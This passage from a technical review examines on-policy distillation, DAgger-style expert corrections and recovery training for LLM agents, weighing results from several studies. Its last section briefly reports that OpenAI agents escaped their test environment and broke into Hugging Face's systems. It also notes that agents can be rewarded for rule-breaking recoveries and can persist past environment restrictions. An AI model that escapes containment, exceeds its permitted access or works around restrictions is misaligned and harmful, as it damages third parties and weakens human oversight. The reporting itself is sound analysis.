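Gu and colleagues published MiniLLM in the same month. Their method also accounts for how each token affects the scores of later ones, whereas GKD and the simple procedure above treat each position separately. On one test, GPT-4 gave answers from a 7-billion-parameter student trained with MiniLLM 76.4% of the reference answers' total score. The figure was 73.7% after standard distillation and 79.0% for the 13-billion-parameter teacher.

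Crediting each token with all later scores made training less stable. Because the scores add up over an answer, early versions favored very short or even empty answers, so Gu and colleagues had to correct for length. Jiang (2026), in a blog post also titled *On-Policy Distillation*, reports that the worst-case variance of the training signal grows with the fourth power of the answer's length under this method, but only with the square when each token is credited with its own score alone. This helps explain why most current systems use only each token's own score.

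### Qwen3, and what the cost comparisons leave out

Much of the later interest came from the 2025 technical report on Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces its figures for the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, starting from a student that had already trained on teacher-written answers:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0% | Not reported |
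| Reinforcement learning added | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation added | 74.4% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation reached a higher score with a tenth of the compute, but the table leaves out the compute used to train the teacher and the model that distillation started from. A company that already has a strong model can ignore the teacher's training when it makes smaller versions, but a company building its strongest model has no such teacher.

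In a similar experiment, Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 prompts with answers written by another model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The company estimates that continuing the fine-tuning to 2 million prompts would have reached the same score but taken 9 to 30 times as much compute.

| Stage | Student's computation (10²⁰ operations) | Teacher's computation (10²⁰ operations) |
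|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the first 400,000 prompts | 3.8 | 8.5 |
| Further fine-tuning (estimated) | 15 | 34 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The lower figure, 9, assumes that the teacher's answers already exist, and the higher one includes the compute needed to write them. Neither includes the first stage, which both routes share. Including it reduces the saving to between 3 and 4.5 times. The compute for fine-tuning was also extrapolated from a trend line, since nobody ran the longer training. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so the improvement from 60% to 70% is three problems. Thinking Machines Lab also sells access to the training software it used, so it has an interest in the result. A large saving still seems likely, but its size depends heavily on what is already available.

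### Merging several specialists

Developers now also use on-policy distillation to combine models of the same size. Training a model to code better can make it worse at something else. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a 309-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi, describes a way to avoid this. Engineers used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of the model for different subjects, then used those copies as teachers for a single student. Each prompt goes to the teacher for its subject. Training can also add an outcome reward to the teacher's score for every token.

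| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (searching the web) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

The student nearly matched or slightly exceeded its best teacher on most of the 12 benchmarks in the report. But it gained less than a third of the possible improvement on web search, and its creative writing got worse. These results contradict the report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain.

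Other developers have adopted similar methods. Li and colleagues list GLM-5 among the models trained this way. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten teachers and compared probabilities over the full vocabulary. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists into one model and, like Agarwal and colleagues, traces the idea to DAgger. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that the successor MiMo-V2.5 also includes a frozen copy of the student among its teachers to limit unwanted changes. Developers have not settled on one divergence; *Micius-Flash* (2026), for example, uses forward KL on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens.

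These reports show that the method works at a large scale. They are weaker evidence that training on the student's own states accounts for the results, because the students also receive token-by-token feedback from specialists that had extra training.

### When the student's text is not worth scoring

Like DAgger's early policies, a weak language model can waste labels, and a teacher may give its bad text high scores. Gu and colleagues found that small students sometimes repeated a phrase over and over and received high scores for it. Once a text has started to repeat itself, another repetition is likely, so the teacher gives it a high probability.

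To remedy this, they sampled each token during training from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student probabilities. The teacher's share resembles the weight β in DAgger, except that it stays fixed. Because the resulting text is not strictly on-policy, they adjusted the weight of each token to compensate.

A more common remedy is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers first. Li and colleagues tested this with 1.7-billion-parameter students and a 4-billion-parameter teacher. One student started on-policy distillation directly, while the other first trained on 200,000 answers from the teacher. The second student was more accurate throughout, and its training was more stable. It also received far more data from the teacher, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a better start from that of the additional examples.

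A better start should help, though, because the student only receives scores for tokens it writes. If it never produces a step the teacher would take, reverse KL on its own text does little to help it find that step. Fine-tuning shows the student the step directly, and on-policy distillation can then make the student more reliable at taking it.

### When the teacher becomes unreliable

On-policy distillation removes the mismatch between the states the student is trained on and the states it reaches in use. But the teacher has to score text it would not have written. Jiang describes this as moving the distribution shift from the student to the teacher. After the student makes a wrong step, the teacher may assign some probability to correcting it and some to continuing as if it were right.

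Li and colleagues measured how much a teacher could help at different points in a student's answer. They cut off student answers of more than 16,000 tokens at various lengths and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of student text, the teacher's continuation was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, the difference was only 2 percentage points.

Unfamiliar text may not be the only reason the teacher's advice is less useful late in a long answer. A teacher that takes over late has less of the answer left to change, and some mistakes may be too deeply embedded to undo. In the DAgger analysis's terms, the expert might be confused, or the state might be hard to recover from.

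The same study varied the maximum length of the answers used for training. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. At 10,000 and 15,000 tokens, training became unstable in its later stages. In the 15,000-token run, the student's predictions first became erratic at the end of its answers, and the problem then spread toward the beginning.

One way to avoid bad labels late in an answer is to limit the length of training answers. Jiang lists studies that detect when the student and teacher have drifted too far apart and ignore everything after that point. Some cut training answers to about 100 tokens and report comparable results. However, these methods leave the student with no labels in the late states where it may most need to recover.

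Jiang's second objection would apply even to a perfect teacher. Suppose the student makes a mistake and the teacher would write "Wait" next. Training can make "Wait" more likely at that point, but the student's answer continued with the mistake, so all later scores apply to the failed attempt and the student isn't shown the rest of the correction. In a later attempt the student may write "Wait", and the teacher can then score what follows. But as Jiang acknowledges, the student then has to produce the correction on its own.

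Jiang's proposed solution is Trajectory-Refined Distillation, in which the teacher rewrites the student's failed answer, keeping the useful parts, and the student trains on the corrected version. The teacher has to generate additional text, and the method fails if the teacher can't repair the answer. Jiang helped develop the method, and the post gives no figures for its results.

### Why a stronger teacher can be worse

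Li and colleagues distilled two teachers into the same 1.5-billion-parameter student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. One teacher was the student after further reinforcement learning. The other was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family with slightly higher scores. Distilling from the first teacher closed more than 80% of the gap between it and the student, while distilling from the second produced no improvement.

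They then reversed the first experiment, using the improved 1.5-billion-parameter model as the student. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning when its teacher was its own earlier version. It fell to about the same level when the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model, even though that model scored slightly higher than the student had. On-policy distillation evidently made the student copy the teacher's way of working, whether or not this improved its answers. This supports Zhang and colleagues' argument that a student's closeness to its teacher is a poor guide to its performance.

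The stronger teacher could still distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one of each from the student, it gave the correct answer a higher average score 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. Li and colleagues suggest that the stronger teacher's scores for individual tokens pulled the student in conflicting directions and partly canceled out, but did not test this.

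A poorly matched teacher can also make training unstable. *MOPD* (2026) replaced a mathematics teacher derived from the student with a much larger model from the same family, whose predictions were less like the student's. Training became steadily less stable, and a version that compared the most likely tokens collapsed after about 18 steps. On one benchmark, that version ended with a score of 0.9, compared to 51.8 with the original teacher.

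Engineers can reduce the mismatch by choosing a teacher derived from the student, or by first fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers. Li and colleagues also improved accuracy by using prompts from the teacher's training, or just by matching the wording of those prompts. But using problems from the teacher's training made the student's answers less varied, so they recommend mixing in other prompts.

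### Self-distillation

An earlier version of a model can also serve as its teacher. Thinking Machines Lab used this to restore an 8-billion-parameter model's ability to follow instructions. Training on a mixture of company documents and chat had lowered the model's instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original model as teacher raised it to 83%. The model's score on questions about the documents also rose, from 36% to 41%.

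A model can learn without a stronger teacher, but it needs extra information to improve. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the teacher is a copy of the student that also receives privileged information, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. The student writes its answer without this information, and the teacher scores it.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tried this on five models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. All five got worse on three sets of competition problems. The average score of the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%. The least affected model lost about 1%.

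A separate test showed that giving the teacher the solution caused the drop. With a larger teacher and no solution, Qwen3-1.7B improved to 39.2%. When the same teacher was given the solution, the student fell to 35.0%. Training answers were limited to 4,096 tokens in both cases, so the limit alone cannot explain the drop.

The damage appeared mainly when the models were allowed long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as the original models or better. With a limit of 32,000 or more, they wrote much shorter answers than the original models and usually did worse.

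Kaur and colleagues think training with the privileged teacher made the students less likely to reconsider their work. A teacher that already has the solution is unlikely to write "wait" or "maybe", so it gives these words low scores, even in attempts that go on to reach the right answer. After training with the larger teacher and the solution, Qwen3-1.7B wrote "wait" 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens, down from 3.9. When the teacher did not have the solution, the rate barely changed. The researchers note that this does not prove that using these words less often caused the loss of accuracy.

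DAgger has the same weakness when its expert has information that the learner lacks. The teacher's choices make sense for a model that has been given the solution, but the student still has to search for it and detect its own mistakes.

Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm than giving it the full solution, and the models stayed closer to their original performance on long answers. Turning off long reasoning during training also prevented the damage to Qwen3-4B but didn't improve the model, which averaged 59.1% before training and 59.0% after. Kaur and colleagues leave open how a reasoning model could benefit from this kind of teacher.

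## What do expert corrections add for agents that act over many turns?

Most of the distillation experiments described so far trained a student on single answers, where a mistake changes only the text that follows. An agent's mistake can also change its environment, and a record of the mistake stays in the agent's input. A coding agent's state can therefore drift from the expert's in both the code and the history of the run.

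An agent's history can drift away from what an expert's would look like even when the code has not changed. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, give an example in which a student model had to fix YamlLint, a program that checks configuration files, because it failed to accept a list of files to skip. The student spent 29 turns searching and rereading the same three files, mostly in blocks of 50 lines. It had edited nothing, but its input now consisted largely of repeated file views, which a competent programmer's record would not contain. A stronger model then took over, read the rest of one file and found two places where the program accepted only a single string. It wrote a script to reproduce the error and fixed the bug after several rounds of testing.

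In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, a blog post on the same work, Lauffer adds that a student can end up in states the expert doesn't visit without making a mistake, just by approaching the problem differently.

### Measuring the drift

Lauffer and colleagues measured this drift in two students, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that other researchers had trained by behavior cloning on runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They collected 50 runs from each student and from Claude on ten software bugs. An embedding model converted the history at each turn into 4,096 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. Lauffer's team fitted a Gaussian distribution to each model's numbers at each turn, then calculated the Fréchet distance between each student and Claude. This distance grows with the gap between the two averages and with any difference in how widely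 the runs are spread.

The distance dipped slightly over the first ten turns, rose sharply until about turn 30, and then rose more slowly. The two students drifted by similar amounts. Two groups of Claude's own runs stayed close together throughout, so the natural spread of runs over time does not fully explain the growth.

The measurement is rough. Each Gaussian was fitted to only ten runs, far too few to estimate the spread of 4,096 numbers reliably. The measurement also counts any difference in the text as drift, including a different but equally good way to fix the bug. It shows that cloning leaves a growing gap between the states in the training data and those the student reaches, but not how much that gap lowers performance.

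Two studies of on-policy distillation measured drift through the teacher's probabilities instead. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calculated the teacher's perplexity on each student turn, which is higher when the teacher gives the student's words lower probabilities. Perplexity rose with the number of turns, and another 100 training steps barely reduced it. *TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the KL divergence between student and teacher also rose with the number of turns on ALFWorld's household tasks. For students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, the divergence grew during training as well, and the success rate fell almost to zero.

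Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence may rise because the student imitates the teacher less well in later turns, or because the teacher's own outputs are uncertain in the states the student has reached. More labels would help in the first case but might not in the second.

### Letting the expert finish the run

Lauffer and colleagues call their method *on-policy expert corrections*. It works as follows:

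1. Software picks a turn between 0 and 30 at random.
2. The student works on the bug until that turn.
3. The expert takes over and finishes the run. The software converts the history to the expert's usual format but does not tell the expert that another model wrote it.
4. The software runs the tests and discards the run if any test fails. It also discards runs that the student finished before the expert could take over.
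5. The student trains on the expert's turns only. Its own turns remain in the input as context.

In the original DAgger, the expert instead suggests one action at every state the student reaches. Lauffer gives two reasons this is awkward for language-model agents. First, tests can only check a finished patch, not a single suggested action. Second, calling the expert at every turn means reprocessing the long history each time. Letting the expert finish the task avoids both problems. Unlike most on-policy distillation, the method also works with commercial models that return only text.

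The disadvantage is that only the expert's first turn follows a history written entirely by the student. As the expert continues, it writes more of the history, and the states become more like those in ordinary demonstrations. For this reason, the RaC robot system ended each episode after the correction. Lauffer and colleagues collected corrections in a single round, so the student's part of the data becomes outdated as training changes the student. They note that DAgger's theoretical guarantee does not apply to their method.

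For the main experiment, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 2,000 of Claude's runs. They then added different sets of training data and tested the resulting models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from software projects.

| Data added | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 expert runs | 34.4% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
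| 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two training sets with about 2,000 runs. The model solved 23 more tasks when corrected runs replaced half of the expert runs, a gain of 4.6 percentage points. The corrected runs also contained fewer expert turns to learn from, because the student had written the beginnings. If the two tests were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points. It is probably smaller because both models attempted the same tasks, but the result needs repeating.

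In early experiments, training on a mixture of corrected and expert runs worked better than training on either kind alone. One likely reason is that the student usually produces the opening turns of a corrected run and isn't trained on them, so it learns little from these runs about how to begin a task.

Corrections are also hardest to collect on the problems where the student most needs them. On 2,308 bugs that earlier language models had solved, 62.3% of the corrected runs passed the tests. On 2,476 harder bugs that the researchers added, only 12% passed.

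### What happens without good labels

When Lauffer and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model on the student's turns as well as the expert's, it scored 31.8%, almost as low as before training. It had scored 40.0% when trained on the expert's turns alone. Both versions were trained on the same successful runs, with the same student-reached states, and differed only in whether training also rewarded the student's actions that led to those states. This is strong evidence that the student's states help only when they come with good labels.

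In another experiment, training the 32-billion-parameter student only on its own successful runs severely reduced its performance, even though every run had passed the tests. These results depend on the model. Training the 7-billion-parameter student on its own successful runs made little difference, and including its turns in the corrected data had no effect.

A successful run can still contain many bad actions. Some bugs were so easy that an agent could get stuck in a loop and still fix them later. The researchers therefore removed any run in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. Without this filter, the larger model scored 36.4% instead of 40.0%. On SWE-bench Lite, a different selection of tasks, the smaller model scored 11% without the filter, compared with 17% with it and 13.3% before training.

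The filter removed only 3.6% of the runs for the larger model and 8.5% for the smaller one, so a few repetitive runs did a lot of damage. The YamlLint run, which the paper presents as training data, has more than 20 file reads in a row and appears to break the filter's rule too, so the filter may also remove some useful examples of an expert rescuing a stuck student.

Lauffer and colleagues also report, on weak evidence, that later handovers help more. They divided the corrected runs into three equal groups by the turn at which the expert took over, and added the same number of expert runs to each. The models trained on these groups scored 31.0% for turns 0 to 6, 32.4% for turns 7 to 15, and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. The best and worst scores differ by eight tasks, and none of the three models did much better than the untrained student, which scored 31.2%.

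It is also unclear whether the corrections specifically taught recovery. GPT-5 classified the failed runs by cause. Among runs that ended without a patch, 58.0% of the original student's got stuck in a loop. That share fell to 50.0% after training on 3,000 expert runs and to 53.7% with the best mixture. The best mixture solved more tasks, but this analysis gives no sign that it was better at escaping loops.

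### Mixing teacher and student turn by turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the original algorithm. As in DAgger, their method picks the teacher or the student at random to act at each turn, and trains the student on the teacher's action for every state in the run. Unlike Lauffer and colleagues, they keep runs that fail the tests, as long as the runs end with a valid patch.

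The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family. Training used SWE-Gym, a collection of real software tasks. The researchers compared their method with SFT, on-policy distillation, and GRPO, a form of outcome-reward reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. They also tested a version in which the student starts a task, the teacher finishes it, and the teacher labels the student's turns as well as its own.

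| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Teacher and student mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

On the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the researchers could run, mixing turn by turn beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points (about 18 tasks) for the smaller student and 3.6 points (about 17 tasks) for the larger. Either difference alone could be due to chance, but the similar results at both sizes make this less likely.

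The comparison with on-policy distillation is the most informative because both methods trained for five rounds and collected 512 runs in each. The other baselines had less data. SFT used only 684 successful runs, and GRPO used 293 tasks.

Although the method resembles DAgger, much of the data came from states that the teacher reached. The teacher took every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in each of the last three, so the student took about 28% of turns on average. Even in the final rounds, the chance that the student would take any given five turns in a row was about 1%, but when tested it had to work alone for up to 100 turns. Because the teacher's share never approached zero, DAgger's guarantee does not apply.

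On-policy distillation let the student take every turn but did worse than turn-by-turn mixing, so the result doesn't show that more on-policy data is always better. Mixing may have done better because the teacher kept the runs in more useful states, or because the student trained on complete teacher actions instead of scores for its own words. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the teacher's share of turns while keeping the type of label the same.

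### Stability and behavior

Li and colleagues also tested the 4-billion-parameter student on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks as it trained. After about 3,000 training samples, the student trained with turn-by-turn mixing solved 20 tasks, compared with 13 for the one trained with on-policy distillation. This fits their explanation that a weak student working alone soon reaches states where the teacher's help is of little use. By the end of training, the student trained with mixing solved 26, while the one trained with SFT had peaked at 20 and fallen to 19. The researchers read this fall as a sign of covariate shift, but the difference is only one task.

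Their drift measurement is more convincing. They let the student work alone on 100 SWE-Gym tasks and calculated its reverse KL divergence from the teacher at each token. Under SFT, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. Under both mixed methods, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. This test measured how closely the student agreed with the teacher in the states the student reached, which is nearer to the error rate in DAgger's theory than Lauffer and colleagues' measure of how far the student's states were from the expert's. Low divergence doesn't guarantee good behavior, since teachers can also score repetitive text highly.

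Claude Opus 4.7 then classified the failures. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model submitted a patch in only 52.1% of runs, but SFT, on-policy distillation and turn-by-turn mixing all raised this to about 98%. Much of the improvement over the untrained model may therefore come from learning to submit a patch at all. Among submitted patches that failed, the share with syntax or runtime errors was 20.3% after SFT, 17.6% after on-policy distillation and 15.9% after mixing.

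Li and colleagues also report that loops accounted for 44.3% of the unsubmitted runs after on-policy distillation, compared with 22.7% after mixing. But nearly every run ended in a submission, so these percentages describe only about seven and ten runs, respectively, and are weak evidence about whether the student learned to escape from loops.

Scores from different studies should not be ranked against each other. SWE-smith-LM-32B was trained on about 5,000 expert runs without corrections, and its developers reported a score of 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly above Lauffer and colleagues' best result. When Lauffer and colleagues tested the same model, it scored 36.4%. That 3.8-point difference is nearly as large as the gain from corrections. SWE-bench Verified also has documented flaws, such as tests that reject correct patches. These flaws affect every method in a study, so comparisons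 within a study are safer. All the students were also far smaller than today's leading models, which may already handle many of the states that the students handled badly.

### Keeping the student close to the teacher

If the teacher's advice gets worse as the student drifts, engineers can limit the drift early in training. Li, Zheng and colleagues also mix teacher and student turns, but they reduce the teacher's share from 100% to zero over the first 80% of training, and the student works alone for the rest. Across three sets of agent tasks, the student's success rate was on average 25.5% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary on-policy distillation. The gain was largest for the smallest student.

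Their method also uses reverse KL as the loss on the student's turns and forward KL on the teacher's. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the usual training formula assumes the student wrote the text, so applying it unchanged to the teacher's text gives a biased estimate.

Wang and colleagues tested two other schedules. In the first, the student works alone for only a few turns at first, and the limit rises during training. In the second, the software replays most of a successful teacher run and the student takes over near the end. The handover then moves earlier until the student does the whole task. The two schedules raised success by up to 18 percentage points over ordinary on-policy distillation. Students trained with the second schedule also solved some tasks that the teacher had failed in ten attempts.

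These schedules protect the quality of the teacher's labels, but for part of training they also keep the student away from the consequences of its mistakes. A student that takes over from a successful run starts in a good state, so it practices finishing the task and learns to recover only from mistakes it makes after the handover. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention* describes a method with the same limitation, MOTAB, in which the software returns to the last safe state and then the teacher takes over. The student therefore sees what it should have done but not how to repair the result.

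Returning to an earlier step can still help by itself if the environment allows it. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested resuming a computer-use agent's failed runs from different earlier steps, including the start and the step just before the error, and found measurable gains from choosing the right one. But outside a simulator, an agent often cannot restore an earlier state, for instance after it has sent an email.

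### Training from failed states

Other methods put the agent in a damaged state and train it to continue from there. An early approach was to insert artificial errors, as in GUI-Reflection, a 2025 training set for phone agents that pairs each error with an immediate correction. But artificial errors may not resemble real ones. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu and colleagues estimate that 71.2% of the errors in GUI-Reflection were execution errors, such as clicking in the wrong place. In the failures they collected from six agents, execution errors made up 19.1%, and most errors came from poor planning or misreading the situation.

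Hu and colleagues therefore built their training data from real failures. They restored the computer to a point after the agent's mistake, gave the model they were training a hint about what had gone wrong, and had it try to finish the task. If it failed, they gave it more specific hints, and if it still failed, they used a stronger model. They kept only successful continuations and removed the hints before training, so the model had to learn to notice the problem by itself.

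This training also helped when nothing had gone wrong at the start. On MyPCBench, a set of desktop tasks, the share of tasks the model solved at least once in three attempts rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. An equal amount of training on ordinary successful runs raised it only to 13.8%. An agent can still make many mistakes of its own after a clean start, so better recovery could explain the difference. The training tasks were built from MyPCBench tasks, but this was equally true of both training sets.

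*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds reinforcement learning. Its agent works in a computer terminal and is based on Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. The researchers saved the machine's state after each failed attempt. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then continued from that state, knowing that the attempt had failed but not which tests it had failed. About 10,000 of the resulting runs passed the quality checks, and the agent first trained on 6,000 of them.

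During reinforcement learning, the software keeps a queue of the agent's recent failures. Each training step uses eight ordinary tasks and two recovery tasks from the queue. For a recovery task, the agent makes 16 attempts from the same damaged state, and training reinforces the actions from successful attempts. The newest failures come first, so the agent practices on mistakes like those it currently makes. This keeps the starting states close to on-policy, as DAgger does, but replaces the expert's label with a test of the final result.

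| Training | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| SFT on recovery runs | 25.8% |
| Standard GRPO | 28.0% |
| Full method with recovery tasks | 34.8% |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so the full method solved about six more than standard GRPO. The trained agent also improved on mathematics problems that required no terminal, with its AIME 2025 score rising from 73.3% to 93.3%. Some of the benefit was therefore probably more general than learning to repair a damaged environment.

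A separate analysis of the agent's mistakes on Terminal-Bench gives more direct evidence about recovery. An AI judge sorted the mistakes into five types and recorded whether the agent recovered, and people then checked its decisions. The full method recovered more often than standard GRPO from every type of mistake, but its recovery rate was still no more than 32% for every type except errors in using tools.

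The two training methods also prepare agents for different situations. Xie and colleagues' agent starts its recovery tasks after a complete failed attempt and is told that the attempt failed. Hu and colleagues' agent starts partway through a run and gets no warning. The second situation is more common in ordinary use, where an agent has to discover a mistake before it can repair it.

Some researchers try to improve recovery by giving the model written lessons from past failures instead of retraining it. *Sentry* (2026) reports that keeping such lessons in the agent's input all the time lowered performance. Advice to broaden a search, for example, is useful only when the search is finding nothing. *Sentry* therefore adds a lesson only when a matching failure occurs.

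## Do frontier agents get comparable recovery training?

Frontier agents, which are built on the most capable models, get part of the recovery training that DAgger provides. Developers train them with outcome-reward reinforcement learning, so the agents practice in states that their own mistakes lead to. However, the agents don't see what an expert would do in those states, and they can earn reward for a recovery that broke the rules.

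### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. It also says that OpenAI's work on Astra's alignment, or getting the model to act as people intend, extended to how the company graded it during reinforcement learning.

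More detail about agent training emerged after an incident in July 2026. During tests of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then reviewed millions of runs from training and testing. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes training tasks in which an agent used tools, for instance to recreate a software library, and received a reward for the result.

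During training, these models probably faced the consequences of their own errors and were rewarded more for attempts that overcame them. These statements do not show how many of the training tasks were long, or whether any began in a damaged state, as Xie and colleagues' recovery tasks did.

There is little independent evidence. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident, but their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training (METR and Redwood Research, 2026). The account of what training rewarded therefore comes from OpenAI itself. It covers only OpenAI, and training at Anthropic or Google may differ.

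Li and colleagues report that Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 were trained with on-policy distillation, a second kind of practice that is closer to DAgger. But a teacher can only pass on recovery skills it has, and MiMo's specialist teachers learned theirs through reinforcement learning. A teacher could also pass on bad habits, and OpenAI plans to run alignment tests even on models it uses only internally or as teachers.

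### How outcome rewards compare with an expert's labels

In their study of DAgger for software agents, Li and colleagues write the main training methods in a common form. Each method tries to raise the average value of

w(s, a) × log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s. The methods differ in where the states and actions come from and in the weight w.

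| Method | States | Actions | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The expert's runs | The expert's | 1 |
| Outcome-reward reinforcement learning | The learner's runs | The learner's | The action's advantage |
| On-policy distillation | The learner's runs | The learner's | log(teacher's probability/student's probability) |
| DAgger | Runs that learner and expert share | The expert's | 1 |

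An action's *advantage* in a given state is the expected result after taking it, minus the average result from that state. If a task is scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, the advantage is how much the action changes the chance of success, assuming the learner makes every later decision.

Reinforcement learning trains on the learner's own states at least as much as DAgger does, because the learner takes every turn. In Li and colleagues' DAgger runs, the teacher took most of the turns. However, Song and Zheng note that the data can come from an older version of the model when engineers collect runs and update the model at the same time. This is more likely with long tasks, since the model may change several times before a run ends.

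The larger difference is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce actions the learner tried. Suppose a coding agent corrupts a configuration file in 1% of its runs and repairs it in 5% of those cases. Only one run in 2,000 then contains a successful repair to reinforce, and if the agent never repaired the file, there would be none. An expert who labeled the agent's states would supply the right repair every time the file was corrupted, or once in 100 runs.

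This limit is easy to calculate for GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task and so provides no training signal when all of them fail or all of them succeed. With 16 attempts from one damaged state, the chance of at least one success is 81% if the agent recovers 10% of the time, 15% if it recovers 1% of the time, and 1.6% if it recovers 0.1% of the time.

For this reason, Li and colleagues trained their GRPO baseline on tasks of moderate difficulty. The baseline's small gains are weak evidence about frontier models, which start with far more skill and therefore succeed more often.

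Outcome rewards are also *sparse*, meaning that a long run may earn only one. Suppose a wrong edit at turn 10 lowers the chance of passing the tests from 60% to 50%. Someone who saw only the final results would need about 200 runs with the edit and 200 without it to clearly distinguish the difference from chance. An expert could point out the error the first time. The model can apply what it learns from one task to others, so training does not have to detect each mistake separately, but the feedback on any single action is still very noisy.

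When a successful run includes a mistake and its repair, training also rewards both. Over many runs, training should still discourage the mistake, because it lowers the success rate. With only a few runs it may not, which could explain why Lauffer and colleagues' student lost nearly all the benefit of the expert's corrections when it also trained on its own turns.

### The case for learning without an expert

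Reinforcement learning judges an action by what happens when the learner carries on alone. This avoids a problem with AggreVaTe, the successor to DAgger in which the expert finishes each run. In Ross and Bagnell's example, the expert can drive a short, narrow road between cliffs, but the learner can't do so reliably. Suppose the expert reaches the goal 99% of the time by the short road and 95% by a longer one, while the learner manages 40% and 80%. AggreVaTe would favor the short road because the expert does better on it, while reinforcement learning would favor the long road, where the learner succeeds twice as often.

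Sound tests of the final result also stay reliable when the run has been strange, since they can check a finished program the same way after 5 turns or 500. But a teacher's advice can get worse late in a long answer, and Li and colleagues question whether on-policy distillation can scale to agents with long tasks.

Finally, there may be no expert to ask, because a company training its strongest model has no better model to imitate, and people can't label every turn of millions of runs. An agent that learns from results can also find ways to fix its mistakes that nobody would have demonstrated.

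OpenAI's experience suggests that newer models respond differently to setbacks. The company built one model to work by itself for very long periods, and announced in May 2026 that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit a restriction in their environment, while the new one often kept trying. OpenAI did not test which part of its training caused the change, but a reward for final results would probably favor this kind of persistence.

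### Evidence from long tasks

OpenAI's researchers now give agents much of their daily work, which provides some evidence about tasks longer than those in most benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours involved at least one human intervention.

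This means that agents completed fewer than half of all the 4 to 8 hour tasks without help, even if every such task succeeded. If 70% succeeded and 55% of the successes involved an intervention, agents would have completed about 32% alone. (These two percentages are only for illustration.)

The figure measures failed recovery only indirectly. A researcher may step in to answer a question or change the goal rather than to fix a mistake, and some agents would have recovered if left alone. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Still, the company concludes that agents need significant human steering to succeed, especially on more complex tasks.

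Each correction of this kind also closely resembles the data HG-DAgger collects, since a person responds to a state that the agent reached. A developer could train on these corrections, but OpenAI presents them as a measure of progress, which doesn't establish that it trains on them.

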